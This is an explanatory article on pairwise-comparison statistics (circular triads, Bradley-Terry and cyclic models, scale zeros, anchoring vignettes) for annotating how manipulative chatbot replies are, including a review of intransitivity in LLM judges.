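*On the method of paired comparisons* (Kendall and Babington Smith, 1940) introduced the standard count of cycles. When one person compares every pair among three items, without ties, there are eight possible sets of answers. In six of them, one item wins twice and the answers fit a ranking. In the other two, each item wins once, forming a cycle called a circular triad. Someone who answers at random will, on average, produce cycles in a quarter of all triads.

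Researchers can count circular triads without inspecting each one. Every triad that fits a ranking has exactly one item that beats the other two, and an item with $a$ wins is the top item in $a(a-1)/2$ triads. With $n$ items, the number of circular triads is therefore

$$d = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} - \sum_i \frac{a_i(a_i-1)}{2}.$$

Five replies form 10 triads. If they win 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 comparisons, they beat both other replies in 6, 1, 1, 1 and 0 triads, respectively. Those 9 triads are not circular, so the remaining one is. Random answers would give 2.5 circular triads on average.

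The number of circular triads is a poor measure of how far someone's judgments are from a ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a person who compares 102 items consistently except for one reversed answer. Picking the lowest item over the one two places above it creates one circular triad, while picking it over the highest creates 100. A single mistake on an easy pair can therefore raise the count more than dozens of contradictions among similar items.

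### Where cycles come from

Noise alone produces many cycles, even when judgments follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. With the original farewell odds of 2, 2 and 4 to 1, an annotator who judges all three pairs with independent errors will produce a cycle 18% of the time. If the odds between neighboring farewells were 9 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, this would fall to 2%.

Extra judgments remove most cycles of this kind. If 15 people judge each pair of farewells and the majority decides, the chance of a cycle drops from 18% to about 1%. The chance stays at 25% only when the items are exactly equal, and in that case the majorities tend to be narrow.

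A second source of cycles is an annotator who weighs different features in different pairs. The psychologist Amos Tversky described a simple way for this to happen. Here it is with manipulative replies in place of his job applicants:

| | Deception | Guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Reply X | 2 | 6 |
| Reply Y | 3 | 4 |
| Reply Z | 4 | 2 |

Suppose an annotator thinks deception matters most but doesn't trust small differences in it. If one reply is more deceptive by over 1 point, the annotator picks it as more manipulative. Otherwise, the annotator picks the one that causes more guilt. X and Y are close on deception, so X wins on guilt, and Y beats Z in the same way. But Z is 2 points more deceptive than X, so Z beats X. The annotator would produce this cycle every time they applied the rule correctly.

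Pooling comparisons from as few as three annotators can also create a cycle, even when each annotator is perfectly consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet found this problem in voting in the 18th century.

| | Most manipulative | Middle | Least manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Annotator 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Annotator 3 | Z | X | Y |

Annotators 1 and 3 pick X over Y, annotators 1 and 2 pick Y over Z, and annotators 2 and 3 pick Z over X. With five people of each type, each comparison splits 10–5, as in the example above.

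There is a limit to how strong such a cycle can be. A consistent person can agree with at most two of its three steps, so if $p_{XY}$ is the share who pick X over Y,

$$p_{XY} + p_{YZ} + p_{ZX} \le 2.$$

Three two-thirds majorities can form a cycle even if every rater is consistent, because a consistent rater can agree with at most two of the three. If the same 15 people had split 11–4 on each comparison, at least three of them would have to have given judgments that form a cycle.

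One person can also produce a Condorcet cycle over time. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a professor who always picks the meeting place closest to where she is teaching. She teaches in three buildings in turn. Although her rule is sensible and never changes, over a term she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each 20 times out of 30. An annotator who has guilt in mind after reading several guilt trips could shift standards in a similar way.

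The pooled results don't show which of these causes produced a cycle, but a small extra study could. The same annotators would judge all three pairs in some triads, then judge them again a few days later. Noise will produce cycles that don't recur consistently, while an annotator who switches between features will tend to repeat the same cycle. If pooling is the cause, most annotators will have no cycle at all.

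### Can one person's judgments really go in circles?

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce cycles. He offered Harvard students five gambles, from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step raised the chance slightly and cut the prize by 25 cents. He showed the chances on cards only as sectors of a disc, so small differences were hard to see. He expected students to choose by prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series, and by the chance of winning when they were far apart.

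Tversky screened 18 students, kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern, and had each judge every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. One student preferred the bigger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighboring gambles, yet chose the last gamble over the first 85% of the time. By his test, five of the eight significantly violated weak transitivity. When he explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

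In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the steps between the chances of winning. This fits his explanation, because larger differences are harder to ignore.

Regenwetter and colleagues dispute what the experiment proves. They argue that much apparent intransitivity comes from chance and from preferences that change between occasions but are consistent at any one moment. When they tested Tversky's data against the limit on Condorcet cycles, six of the eight students exceeded it, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain.

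They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles, which gave 54 sets of choices. Only two significantly exceeded the limit, both from the same student, and a 5% test would flag two or three by chance.

However, data that fit a model of shifting preferences don't prove that preferences shifted. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery et al., 2024) reviewed Tversky's experiment and four replications. Bayesian analyses of the replications had found strong evidence against weak transitivity for over 20% of participants and against the shifting-preferences model for about a quarter.

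Ranyard and colleagues also tested two explanations in which people compare gambles feature by feature. One resembles Tversky's rule of ignoring small differences. In the other, people weigh all the differences, but a large difference can count for more than several small ones combined. A model that allows violations of weak transitivity fit best for two-thirds of the participants for whom the models made predictions.

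So some people probably do make choices that form cycles, at least with gambles designed to produce them. Annotators comparing manipulativeness could do the same, since guilt and deception are hard to weigh against each other. But 20% is not an estimate of how many would do so on ordinary conversations.

### How often judges produce cycles

Language-model judges also make comparisons that form cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used two older OpenAI models to compare chatbots' responses to the same instructions. Tripathi and colleagues ran a similar check on two Llama 3 models. The table compares both studies' results with the averages for the students in the 2011 gamble experiment, calculated from the published counts of circular triads.

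| Judge | Share of triples with a cycle |
|---|---|
| Random answers | 25% |
| Students, two sets of cash gambles | 11% and 12% |
| Students, gambles for prizes such as movie rentals | 3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21% to 23% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4% to 8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.6% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than random. For over 96% of instructions, the order of the responses affected at least one of its three comparisons. Xu and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. This cancels a preference for the first position, but the averages contain little other information if the judge can barely tell the responses apart.

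GPT-4-Turbo's choices were more like those of a careful annotator, with some noise. It produced cycles least often when the responses came from chatbots of clearly different quality and most often when all three chatbots were similar. But in some cycles, reversing the order of the responses changed none of its choices, so position bias can't be the only cause. Xu and colleagues suggest the model may have applied different criteria to different pairs.

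Adding a checklist to the prompt slightly reduced the number of cycles, while allowing ties increased it. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles, perhaps because written reasoning gives the judge more chances to focus on a different feature in each comparison.

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all the instructions, no three of the 20 chatbots still formed a cycle. A team that wants to know which chatbot is more manipulative across thousands of conversations can therefore worry less about cycles than a team that needs a label for each conversation.

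Smaller violations remained, and they affected rankings based on a single opponent. Some leaderboards compare every chatbot with one fixed baseline. When Xu and colleagues changed the baseline, only 61% of the chatbots kept their rank on average. When they instead compared every chatbot with every other and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, the resulting ranking was closer to one based on human votes, with the rank correlation rising from 0.950 to 0.964. The model can't represent cycles, but it averages over many opponents, so the ranking depends less on any one of them.

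*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 68% intransitivity for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max. It measures the share of responses that belong to any cycle among seven answers to a question, rather than the share of triads that are circular. Suppose a judge's choices all follow a single ranking of seven responses, except that it prefers the worst to the best. Only 5 of the 35 triads are circular, or 14%, but all seven responses belong to a cycle, so this measure gives 100%.

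Yu and colleagues also counted a pair as tied when reversing its order changed the judge's choice. If X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, but X beats Z, the three together count as intransitive. Any judge that can't detect small differences will produce this pattern, even if the quality has a single dimension. The 68% therefore doesn't show that Qwen2.5-Max was less consistent than GPT-3.5-Turbo.

They then trained a smaller judge on Qwen2.5-Max's comparisons. Removing the comparisons that broke the overall order, about a fifth of the data, reduced the smaller judge's intransitivity from 64% to 51%, but its agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. Consistency is much easier to improve than validity. Filtering out cycles can also hide a genuine second dimension.

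The human rates above come from choices between gambles, so they are a weak guide to how often people would contradict themselves about emotional pressure. In the sound experiment by Crispino and colleagues, most listeners contradicted themselves at least once, but that is a share of listeners, not of triads. A labeling project can measure its own rate with little work. If each annotator compares every pair in a set of five replies, that takes ten comparisons and gives ten triads to check for cycles. A few such sets would show whether the annotators' rate is closer to 3% or to 25%.

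### Models that keep the cycle

The most direct way to represent cycles is to add a separate adjustment for each pair. Spearing and colleagues write the log-odds that item $i$ beats item $j$ as

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \lambda_i - \lambda_j + \theta_{ij}.$$

In the 10–5 cycle, the three intensities are equal and $\theta$ is 0.69 for each step. A large collection has thousands of pairs, so estimating a separate $\theta$ for each would mostly fit noise. Spearing and colleagues instead sort the pairs into a few groups, and the pairs in each group share one $\theta$. Their model predicted held-out baseball games better than the Bradley-Terry model did in all nine seasons they studied.

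Another approach gives items positions in two dimensions. In the blade-chest model, which Chen and Joachims published in 2016, each item has a "blade" for attack and a "chest" that others can hit. The simplest version adds two numbers per item to the ordinary intensity:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \lambda_i - \lambda_j + b_i c_j - b_j c_i.$$

These values reproduce the 10–5 cycle, with all three intensities set to 0:

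| | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reply X | 0.89 | 0 |
| Reply Y | −0.45 | 0.77 |
| Reply Z | −0.45 | −0.77 |

For X against Y, the formula gives 0.89 × 0.77 = 0.69, or odds of 2 to 1. Y beats Z and Z beats X by the same odds. Plotted, the three replies are evenly spaced around a circle. The two numbers needn't correspond to a nameable quality such as guilt or deception, so someone would still have to read the replies to work out what the second dimension means.

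A model by Makhijani and Ugander (2019) is easier to interpret. Each item has an odd number of features, such as guilt, deception and flattery, and wins a comparison if it beats the other item on most of them. The features play the same role as the three annotators in Condorcet's example, so even a judge who counts features fairly can produce a cycle.

Researchers who mainly want to know how much of the data fits a ranking can use a Hodge decomposition, which splits the log-odds for each pair into a part that comes from differences between scores and a part that comes from cycles. When every pair has a result, an item's score is the sum of its log-odds against the other items, divided by the number of items. Subtracting the difference between two items' scores from their log-odds leaves the cyclic part.

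In the earlier variation on the farewell example, C beat A only 9–6, so the results contained no cycle but didn't quite fit the model.

| Comparison | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.693 | 0.366 | 0.327 |
| C over B | 0.693 | 0.366 | 0.327 |
| C over A | 0.405 | 0.732 | −0.327 |

The ranking part puts A, B and C at 0, 0.37 and 0.73, which matches the Bradley-Terry fit to two decimals, though the two can differ more with other data. The sums of squares of the two parts add up to the sum of squares of the original log-odds, so we can calculate each part's share. The ranking part accounts for 71% of the total and the cyclic part for 29%. In the 10–5 cycle, the cyclic part would account for 100%.

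With only 15 judgments per pair, much of a cyclic part could be noise. Okahara and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian version whose prior pulls the cyclic part toward zero unless the data clearly support it. The model can also test whether known features of the pairs explain the cycles. In a labeling project, that could show whether cycles arise mainly when annotators compare guilt trips with lies. The model also estimates the probability that the items satisfy each version of transitivity, and it produces a ranking that groups items together when the data can't order them. They tried it on dominance contests between animals, not on text.

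Low-rank models are designed for larger and sparser datasets. They describe a table of the log-odds for every pair of items. The table's rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build it, and a Bradley-Terry table has a rank of at most 2. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) allows more patterns but limits their total size, so the model can fill in missing pairs without treating every odd result as a new pattern. The Bradley-Terry and blade-chest models are special cases of this model.

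Lee and Chen applied the method to professional matches in the strategy game *StarCraft II* and estimated that more than 70% of triplets of players violated strong transitivity. This condition is easy to violate. If winning probabilities were completely random, 75% of triplets would violate it, although only 25% would form cycles.

When there is a real cycle, no single manipulativeness score can explain every comparison, so none of these models produces one. A project that needs one number can use an item's average chance of beating the others, but this depends on which other items are in the dataset. For example, adding fifty lies could raise or lower a guilt trip's score. The extra dimensions are worth keeping if they predict new comparisons better than the Bradley-Terry model does; otherwise, the cycles were probably noise.

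### Why ratings never form cycles

If X's rating is higher than Y's and Y's is higher than Z's, X's must be higher than Z's. One set of ratings therefore can't contain a cycle, even if the annotator's pairwise choices would. Someone who would pick X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X might give all three a 5. A single ranking or best-worst answer can't contain a cycle either, because the format requires a consistent order.

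Averaging ratings also hides Condorcet cycles. Suppose each of the three annotators in the earlier table gives a 3 to the reply they find most manipulative, a 2 to the middle one and a 1 to the least. Every reply then averages 2, but the cycle reappears if we convert each annotator's ratings into comparisons and take majority votes.

Orderly ratings are therefore not evidence that manipulativeness is one-dimensional. An annotator can combine guilt and deception into one number, and two replies can both get a 5 for different reasons. Asking about guilt and deception separately gives better evidence. If the two sets of ratings put the replies in different orders, a single manipulativeness score depends on how much weight each feature gets. Asking separately also helps with comparisons, because an annotator who is asked only which reply causes more guilt has less reason to switch to judging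 deception partway through a cycle.

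## What relative scores cannot say, and how anchors restore it

Even when comparisons fit a single scale perfectly, they can't show whether a response is manipulative. Annotators could all agree that farewell C puts more pressure on the user than farewell A whether both are manipulative or neither is. More comparisons won't help, and a short proof explains why.

### Why the scale has no zero

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their latent intensities. Suppose we add the same constant $c$ to every intensity:

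$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-[(\lambda_i+c)-(\lambda_j+c)]}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)}}.$$

The constant cancels, so every predicted comparison stays the same. The likelihood is computed from these predictions and doesn't change either, so no number of comparisons can provide evidence for one value of $c$ over another. Intensities of 0, 0.69 and 1.39 fit the farewell data exactly as well as −5, −4.31 and −3.61.

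Longer rankings don't determine absolute intensity, because adding $c$ to every intensity multiplies every strength by $e^c$, which cancels from the top and bottom of each fraction in the Plackett-Luce formula.

Researchers therefore choose the zero themselves. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists two common choices: making all the scores add up to zero, or setting one item's score to zero. Elo's starting rating of 1500 is a similar convention. A Bayesian prior centered on 0 also sets a definite zero, but that zero comes from the analyst, not the annotators.

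Relative scores have no meaningful zero, so no score marks the point where manipulation begins. A team therefore can't use them to decide which replies to block or to estimate prevalence, the share of an app's replies that are manipulative.

Comparing versions of a chatbot is just as difficult. Suppose a developer retrains a companion chatbot and the intensity of every farewell falls by 2 units. If annotators compare the new farewells only with each other, they will make the same choices as before, and the scores will show no improvement. For the same reason, scores from two separately labeled batches of conversations can't be compared directly.

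A reward model's scores can include a different arbitrary constant for each prompt, because annotators usually compare only responses to the same prompt. A response that scores 3 on one prompt therefore isn't necessarily better than one that scores 1 on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating these raw scores as absolute measures of quality.

### The same comparisons with different rates of manipulation

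Suppose we also ask annotators whether each farewell is manipulative, and they say yes when it seems to exceed some threshold $t$. If the threshold is on the same scale as the intensities, the chance of a yes is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\lambda_i-t)}}.$$

Here are the rates for two groups of annotators, one with a low threshold and one with a high threshold.

| | Farewell A | Farewell B | Farewell C |
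|---|---|---|---|
| Latent intensity | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Share who say yes, threshold of 0 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Share who say yes, threshold of 2.08 | 11% | 20% | 33% |

In comparisons, both groups would pick B over A and C over B two-thirds of the time, and C over A 80% of the time. But on average, 66% of the first group would say yes to a farewell, and only 21% of the second would. Someone who had only the comparisons couldn't tell which group had made them.

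This example assumes that judging a farewell against the threshold is as noisy as judging it against another farewell. In Thurstone's terms, a comparison involves two varying impressions, while a yes/no answer involves one impression and a threshold that may also vary. If yes/no answers were half as noisy as comparisons, a threshold of 2.08 would give rates of 2%, 6% and 20%.

Researchers who have both comparisons and yes/no answers can check the assumption of equal noise by plotting the log-odds of a yes against the Bradley-Terry scores. Equal noise should give a line with a slope of 1. A slope of 2 would mean that the yes/no answers had half the noise.

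### The unit depends on the annotators

Bradley-Terry scores measure distance in units of the annotators' noise, so the size of a unit can also change from project to project. Suppose a second group of annotators perceives the same farewells in the same way, but with half the noise. The log-odds double, so B now beats A 80% of the time and C beats A 94% of the time. The scores become 0, 1.39 and 2.77. Farewell B now has the score that C had with the first group, although its text is the same.

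A wide spread of scores can therefore mean that the replies vary a lot or that the annotators were careful. The relative sizes of the gaps are more dependable. In both groups, B is halfway between A and C.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for annotators who don't attend fully to a pair. They may fall back on a default, such as preferring the more concise text. Without further assumptions, their comparisons can't separate the real intensities from the effects of attention and defaults. Comparisons shaped by a consistent default can even fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly while reversing the order of some items, so a good fit doesn't show that annotators judged the intended quality.

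### Best-worst scores depend on the collection

Simple best-worst scores have a different weakness, which is that they depend on the other items in the collection. Suppose annotators make no mistakes and each set contains four replies drawn at random from a large collection. If a reply is more pressuring than a share $p$ of the collection, its expected score is

$$p^3 - (1-p)^3.$$

The first term is the chance that all three other replies are milder, and the second is the chance that all three are stronger. A guilt trip that is stronger than 80% of ordinary farewells scores 0.50. The same guilt trip scores −0.32 in a collection full of threats, where it is stronger than only 30% of the replies.

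The average score is also fixed in advance. Every answer names one reply as "most" and one as "least", so if all replies appear equally often, their scores average zero. If a team scores two versions of a chatbot in separate collections, both will average zero, even if one is far more manipulative.

Converting relative scores to a familiar scale doesn't make them absolute. In their study of excessive praise, Vennemeyer and colleagues mapped best-worst scores linearly onto a scale from 1 to 7. If such a mapping multiplies each score by 3 and adds 4, a sentence with an average score gets a 4 whether the collection consists of polite acknowledgments or gushing compliments.

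The purpose of the linear mapping was to compare human scores with a language model's. The model rated each sentence from 1 to 7, using seven reference sentences from the annotated collection. "Yes, that's correct" stood for 1 and "You're doing a great job!" for 5. These examples give the numbers a meaning that the mapping can't provide.

The reference sentences also improved agreement with the human scores. For GPT-5.4, weighted kappa rose from 0.446 to 0.621 when it labeled the target and strength of praise together. Weighted kappa is lower when a model's scores are consistently too high or too low, so part of this gain could come from a better match between the model's scale and the human one. But the ordinary correlation, which linear rescaling doesn't change, also rose from 0.498 to 0.633.

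The choice of zero matters again when we add up the strength of all the praise in a response. Suppose one response has three sentences rated 2 and another has one sentence rated 6. If we divide the ratings by 7 to put them between 0 and 1, both responses total 0.86. If we instead subtract 1 and divide by 6, they total 0.50 and 0.83. The sentences rank in the same order either way, but the choice of zero determines whether the two responses contain equal praise.

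Vennemeyer and colleagues also use absolute judgments. The model first classifies each sentence as praise or not, and sentences without praise add nothing to the total. Yes/no labels then set the zero of the final score for excess, because the training method pushed responses labeled "appropriate" toward 0 and responses labeled "excessive" above 0.05. The zero therefore reflects the standards of the two researchers who supplied the labels, and the educators in the study only partly shared those standards.

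### Why "much more" doesn't supply a zero

Graded comparisons contain more information than simple ones, but only about differences. "C is much more manipulative than A" could describe a mild guilt trip compared with a plain farewell, or a threat compared with a guilt trip, so we can't tell from it how manipulative either C or A is.

Fang and colleagues describe a family of models that covers simple choices, ties, graded answers and exact numerical differences. In all of them, the probability of an answer depends only on $\lambda_i - \lambda_j$, so a constant added to every score still cancels.

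Graded answers such as "much more" might help set a common unit for different groups' scales. Suppose one group starts saying "much more" at a gap of 2 units on its scale, and a noisier group starts at a gap of 1 unit on its own. If both groups mean the same thing by "much", one unit on the second scale equals two on the first. But people may use "much" as differently as they use a 6 or a 7.

An answer can show where the threshold lies only if it refers to the threshold. A project could therefore offer "neither is manipulative" and "both are manipulative" alongside the usual choice between two replies. "About the same" is not enough, because two replies can be equally harmless or equally manipulative.

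### What comparisons hide about disagreement

Anonymous comparisons also give researchers little evidence about why people disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) studies what researchers can learn from a forced choice when they don't know who gave each answer. Three very different groups of annotators could produce the same 50–50 split between B and C.

| Group | The same person's answers to a repeated question | If annotators may decline to choose |
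|---|---|---|
| Everyone's opinion changes at random | Differ half the time | Nobody declines |
| Half firmly believe B is worse, half C | Never differ | Nobody declines |
| Nobody can choose, so everyone guesses | Differ half the time | Everyone declines |

A team could collect more answers from the first of these groups, keep separate scores for the two camps in the second, and reconsider the question for the third.

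Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeating questions reveals how much of the disagreement is persistent, while letting people decline reveals how often they have no choice to report. Only a project that does both can distinguish all three groups. If $D_{\text{diff}}$ is how often two different people disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one person's two answers disagree, then

$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}}).$$

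Here $\tau$ measures persistent disagreement between people, from 0 for none to 1 when they split into two equal groups whose members never change their answers. If different people disagree 50% of the time and individuals contradict themselves 10% of the time, $\tau$ is 0.8. Unless the same people answer the same question more than once, $\tau$ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.89 even when two-thirds of answers favor C.

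The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent, given their stable opinion. Annotators who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would make the disagreement look more persistent than it is. The estimates are also noisy. With 64 repeated judgments of one pair, the standard error of $\tau$ can be about 0.13, so most projects would do better to estimate an average over many pairs. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data.

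More generally, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports that pairwise comparisons can't identify the distribution of annotator types, such as people who mind guilt trips most and people who mind flattery most. According to the paper, researchers need rankings of at least three items to do that.

Rankings can help distinguish disagreement from guessing. Suppose half of the annotators would order three farewells A, B, C and the other half would order them C, B, A. In pairwise comparisons, every pair splits 50–50, as it would if everyone guessed. But if each person ranks all three farewells, the two camps produce only two orders, while guessing produces all six.

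Extra assumptions can sometimes take the place of rankings. Fang and colleagues give the formula for a mixture of $H$ types, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \omega_h\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\lambda_i^{(h)}-\lambda_j^{(h)})}},$$

where $\omega_h$ is the share of annotators who belong to type $h$. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) shows that with exactly two types and enough items, the scores of both types can be recovered except in special cases. Two camps of equal size with exactly opposite scores are one such case, since every pair then splits 50–50. In practice, nobody knows in advance that there are exactly two types.

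Recording who made each comparison lets models like Simpson and Gurevych's estimate patterns of opinion, though only with further assumptions.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that anonymous comparisons can't reveal even the average of people's scores. Suppose 60% of annotators place C above B by 2 units, while 40% place B above C by 5. B is 0.8 units higher on average, but C wins 53% of the comparisons, because someone who sees a large difference still gets only one vote.

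### Ratings aren't fully absolute either

Absolute ratings also lack a natural zero, since a strict annotator may give a 3 to something a lenient annotator would give a 7. In the painting experiment by Zhao and colleagues, experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, even though all of them could look at reference paintings for each score. Some of that range may reflect differences between the paintings, since experts in different categories rated different ones.

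The objection is correct, and the shift proof also applies to ratings. In the many-facet Rasch model, adding 1 to every item's intensity and to every threshold between ratings leaves every predicted rating unchanged.

Unlike comparisons, ratings show where items fall relative to the annotators' thresholds. Yes/no answers would distinguish the group that called farewell A manipulative 50% of the time from the group that did so 11% of the time. The zero point depends on the group's thresholds and is not a property of the text. But if the group is a random sample of an app's users, it is still useful to know that a third of users would call a text manipulative.

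### Linking separate batches

To compare two batches, a team can include some of the same items in both. Suppose two shared replies score 0 and 2 in the first batch but −1 and 0 in the second. The gap between them is twice as large in the first batch, so the team multiplies the second batch's scores by 2, then adds 2 to make the shared replies match. A new reply that scored 1.5 in the second batch scores 5 on the first batch's scale.

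With only two shared replies, an error in either one's score would distort the whole conversion. Averaging over more shared replies reduces this problem. If the batches already use the same units and each shared reply's score has a standard error of 0.5 in each batch, ten shared replies give an estimate of the shift between batches with a standard error of about 0.22.

The same method works for successive versions of a chatbot. The team compares replies from each new version with a fixed set of old replies. If the new replies have become milder, annotators will pick them as the more manipulative less often. The fixed set should cover the whole range of manipulativeness, because if a new reply is judged more manipulative than every item in the set, the comparisons can't show by how much. Annotators' standards can also change over the years, and comparisons with the fixed set can't show whether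 people now see the old replies differently.

Zhao and colleagues used a similar design to score about 3,000 paintings with a language model that can view images. The model first compared every pair among 50 paintings. They kept those 50 scores fixed, then had the model compare each remaining painting with ten of the 50. This took 30,725 prompts instead of the about 4.5 million needed to compare every possible pair.

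Their last step shows that linking alone doesn't make a scale absolute. To convert the results to a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the lowest-scoring painting 1.19 and the highest 4.81 whatever their quality, so the weakest painting in a collection of masterpieces would still get 1.19.

They then trained the model on these scores. Its average rating for the experts' 150 paintings was 2.84, close to the experts' 2.95, while the untrained model's was 4.48. But the conversion tends to put the average near the middle of the scale, and the 150 paintings included good, medium and poor ones by design, so their average was likely to be near the middle too. A collection of mostly poor paintings would be a harder test.

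### Anchoring vignettes

Reference texts give the points on a scale a shared meaning, but annotators can still interpret those points differently. Anchoring vignettes measure those differences and correct for them. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced the method in 2004 to compare survey answers from people who use the same words differently. Respondents rate their own situation and those of a few fictional people. Because everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in how they rate the fictional people reveal differences in their standards.

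In one example, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did. Relative to the vignettes, the order reversed.

For labeling, each annotator would rate a few fixed conversations, called vignettes, along with the real ones. The researcher would then record whether each real reply falls below, between or above the vignettes. The strict and lenient annotators from the first example, for instance, might both rate one mild vignette and one harsh one.

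| | Mild vignette | Farewell B | Farewell C | Harsh vignette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict annotator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Lenient annotator | 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

Both annotators put B between the two vignettes, although one gave it a 2 and the other a 5. They still differ on C because the scale stops at 7, so the lenient annotator can't rate the harsh vignette any higher. Vignettes can't recover differences that fall beyond the ends of the scale.

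The method assumes that annotators apply the same standards to the vignettes as to the real items, and that they all perceive the vignettes in the same way. The second assumption is doubtful for manipulativeness. If some people consider flattery harmless, a vignette about flattery will make them look lenient about everything, including guilt trips. Vignettes about several tactics would show whether an annotator is lenient in general or only about one tactic.

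### One yes/no question per item

The most direct way to restore a threshold is to ask annotators whether each item is manipulative. In the earlier example, one group said yes to farewells A, B and C 11%, 20% and 33% of the time. Together with the comparison scores, these rates imply a threshold of 2.08. Subtracting it from the comparison scores gives −2.08, −1.39 and −0.69. Zero now means that half of the group would say yes, so a negative score means that most of the group wouldn't call that farewell manipulative.

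*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) applies the same idea to reward models. It adds an "outside option", which lets the annotator reject a response instead of choosing it over another. The score becomes the log-odds of choosing the response over rejecting it, so a positive score means the response is acceptable. Responses to the same prompt keep their order, because subtracting the threshold shifts all their scores by the same amount.

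This needs few extra answers because all the items can share one threshold. Suppose a team already has good comparison scores for 500 replies spread over the same range as the three farewells, and asks one yes/no question about each. The threshold would have a standard error of about 0.11 units. If the replies are a random sample of what the app sends, the team can also estimate that 21% of answers about all the app's replies would be yes, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

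The team must still decide what it means by prevalence. In this example, the average reply gets a yes from 21% of people, but no reply gets a yes from a majority. The team could therefore report the share of manipulative replies as either 21% or 0%.

The threshold also depends on who answers the questions. If one person answers all 500, the threshold will be that person's own. Spreading the questions across many annotators gives a threshold closer to the group's, although it won't exactly match the average of their individual thresholds.

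### Combining ratings with comparisons

Because their experts had agreed more when comparing paintings than when rating them, Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to determine the order of their 150 paintings and a few ratings to set the scale.

For each category and quality, they picked up to two anchor paintings with average ratings near 2, 3 and 4, choosing those on which the experts disagreed least. They then fitted scores in two ways. One used Elo, repeatedly going through the comparisons and moving each anchor 15% of the way toward its target after every pass. The other used Davidson's model for ties, with a penalty for moving anchors away from their ratings. Both methods converted the fitted score $q$ to the five-point scale with

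$$\text{score} = 1 + \frac{4}{1+e^{-(aq+b)}},$$

where they chose $a$ and $b$ to match the anchors' ratings.

The same formula can put the farewells on a five-point scale. Suppose experts agree that A is a 2 and C is a 4. Their intensities are 0 and 1.39, so $a = 1.58$ and $b = -1.10$, which gives B a score of 3. Two ratings are enough to convert all three relative scores to absolute ones. If the experts had instead agreed on 1.5 and 2.5, B would have scored about 1.9 with the same comparisons.

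The scores from Elo and Davidson's model differed by an average of 0.282 points on the five-point scale without the pull toward the anchors, and by 0.157 points with it.

| | Without anchors | With anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between the two methods | 0.282 | 0.157 |
| Rank correlation between the two methods | 0.9993 | 0.9951 |

The two methods already agreed almost perfectly on the order, and the anchors slightly reduced that agreement. The anchors helped only with the distances and the position of the scale, as we would expect from the shift proof.

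However, closer agreement doesn't show that the scores are more accurate, because pulling two methods toward the same ratings tends to make them agree even if the ratings are wrong. Zhao and colleagues also tried several distances between anchor levels and compared them on the same agreement measures. With the widest setting, the average difference was 0.241, only a little better than without anchors. A stronger test would check whether the combined scores predict ratings by new experts.

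When five experts rate each painting, they will appear to agree on some paintings by luck, and choosing the paintings with the least disagreement as anchors favors those cases. Having a few more experts rate the chosen anchors would reveal the problem with little extra work.

The number of anchors can also matter. Zhao and colleagues tested 5 and 10 anchors for converting their image model's scores to the five-point scale. The model's rank correlation with the expert scores was about 0.70 in both cases, so the order was about equally good. Its ordinary correlation was 0.565 with 5 anchors and 0.695 with 10, which means the distances between scores were less accurate with 5.

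Comparisons between categories depend even more on the ratings. No expert compared a landscape with a figure painting, and a different panel rated each category. The shared scale works only if a 3 from the landscape panel means the same as a 3 from the figure-painting panel. A labeling project would have the same problem if one team rated companion apps and another rated shopping assistants, with no conversations in common.
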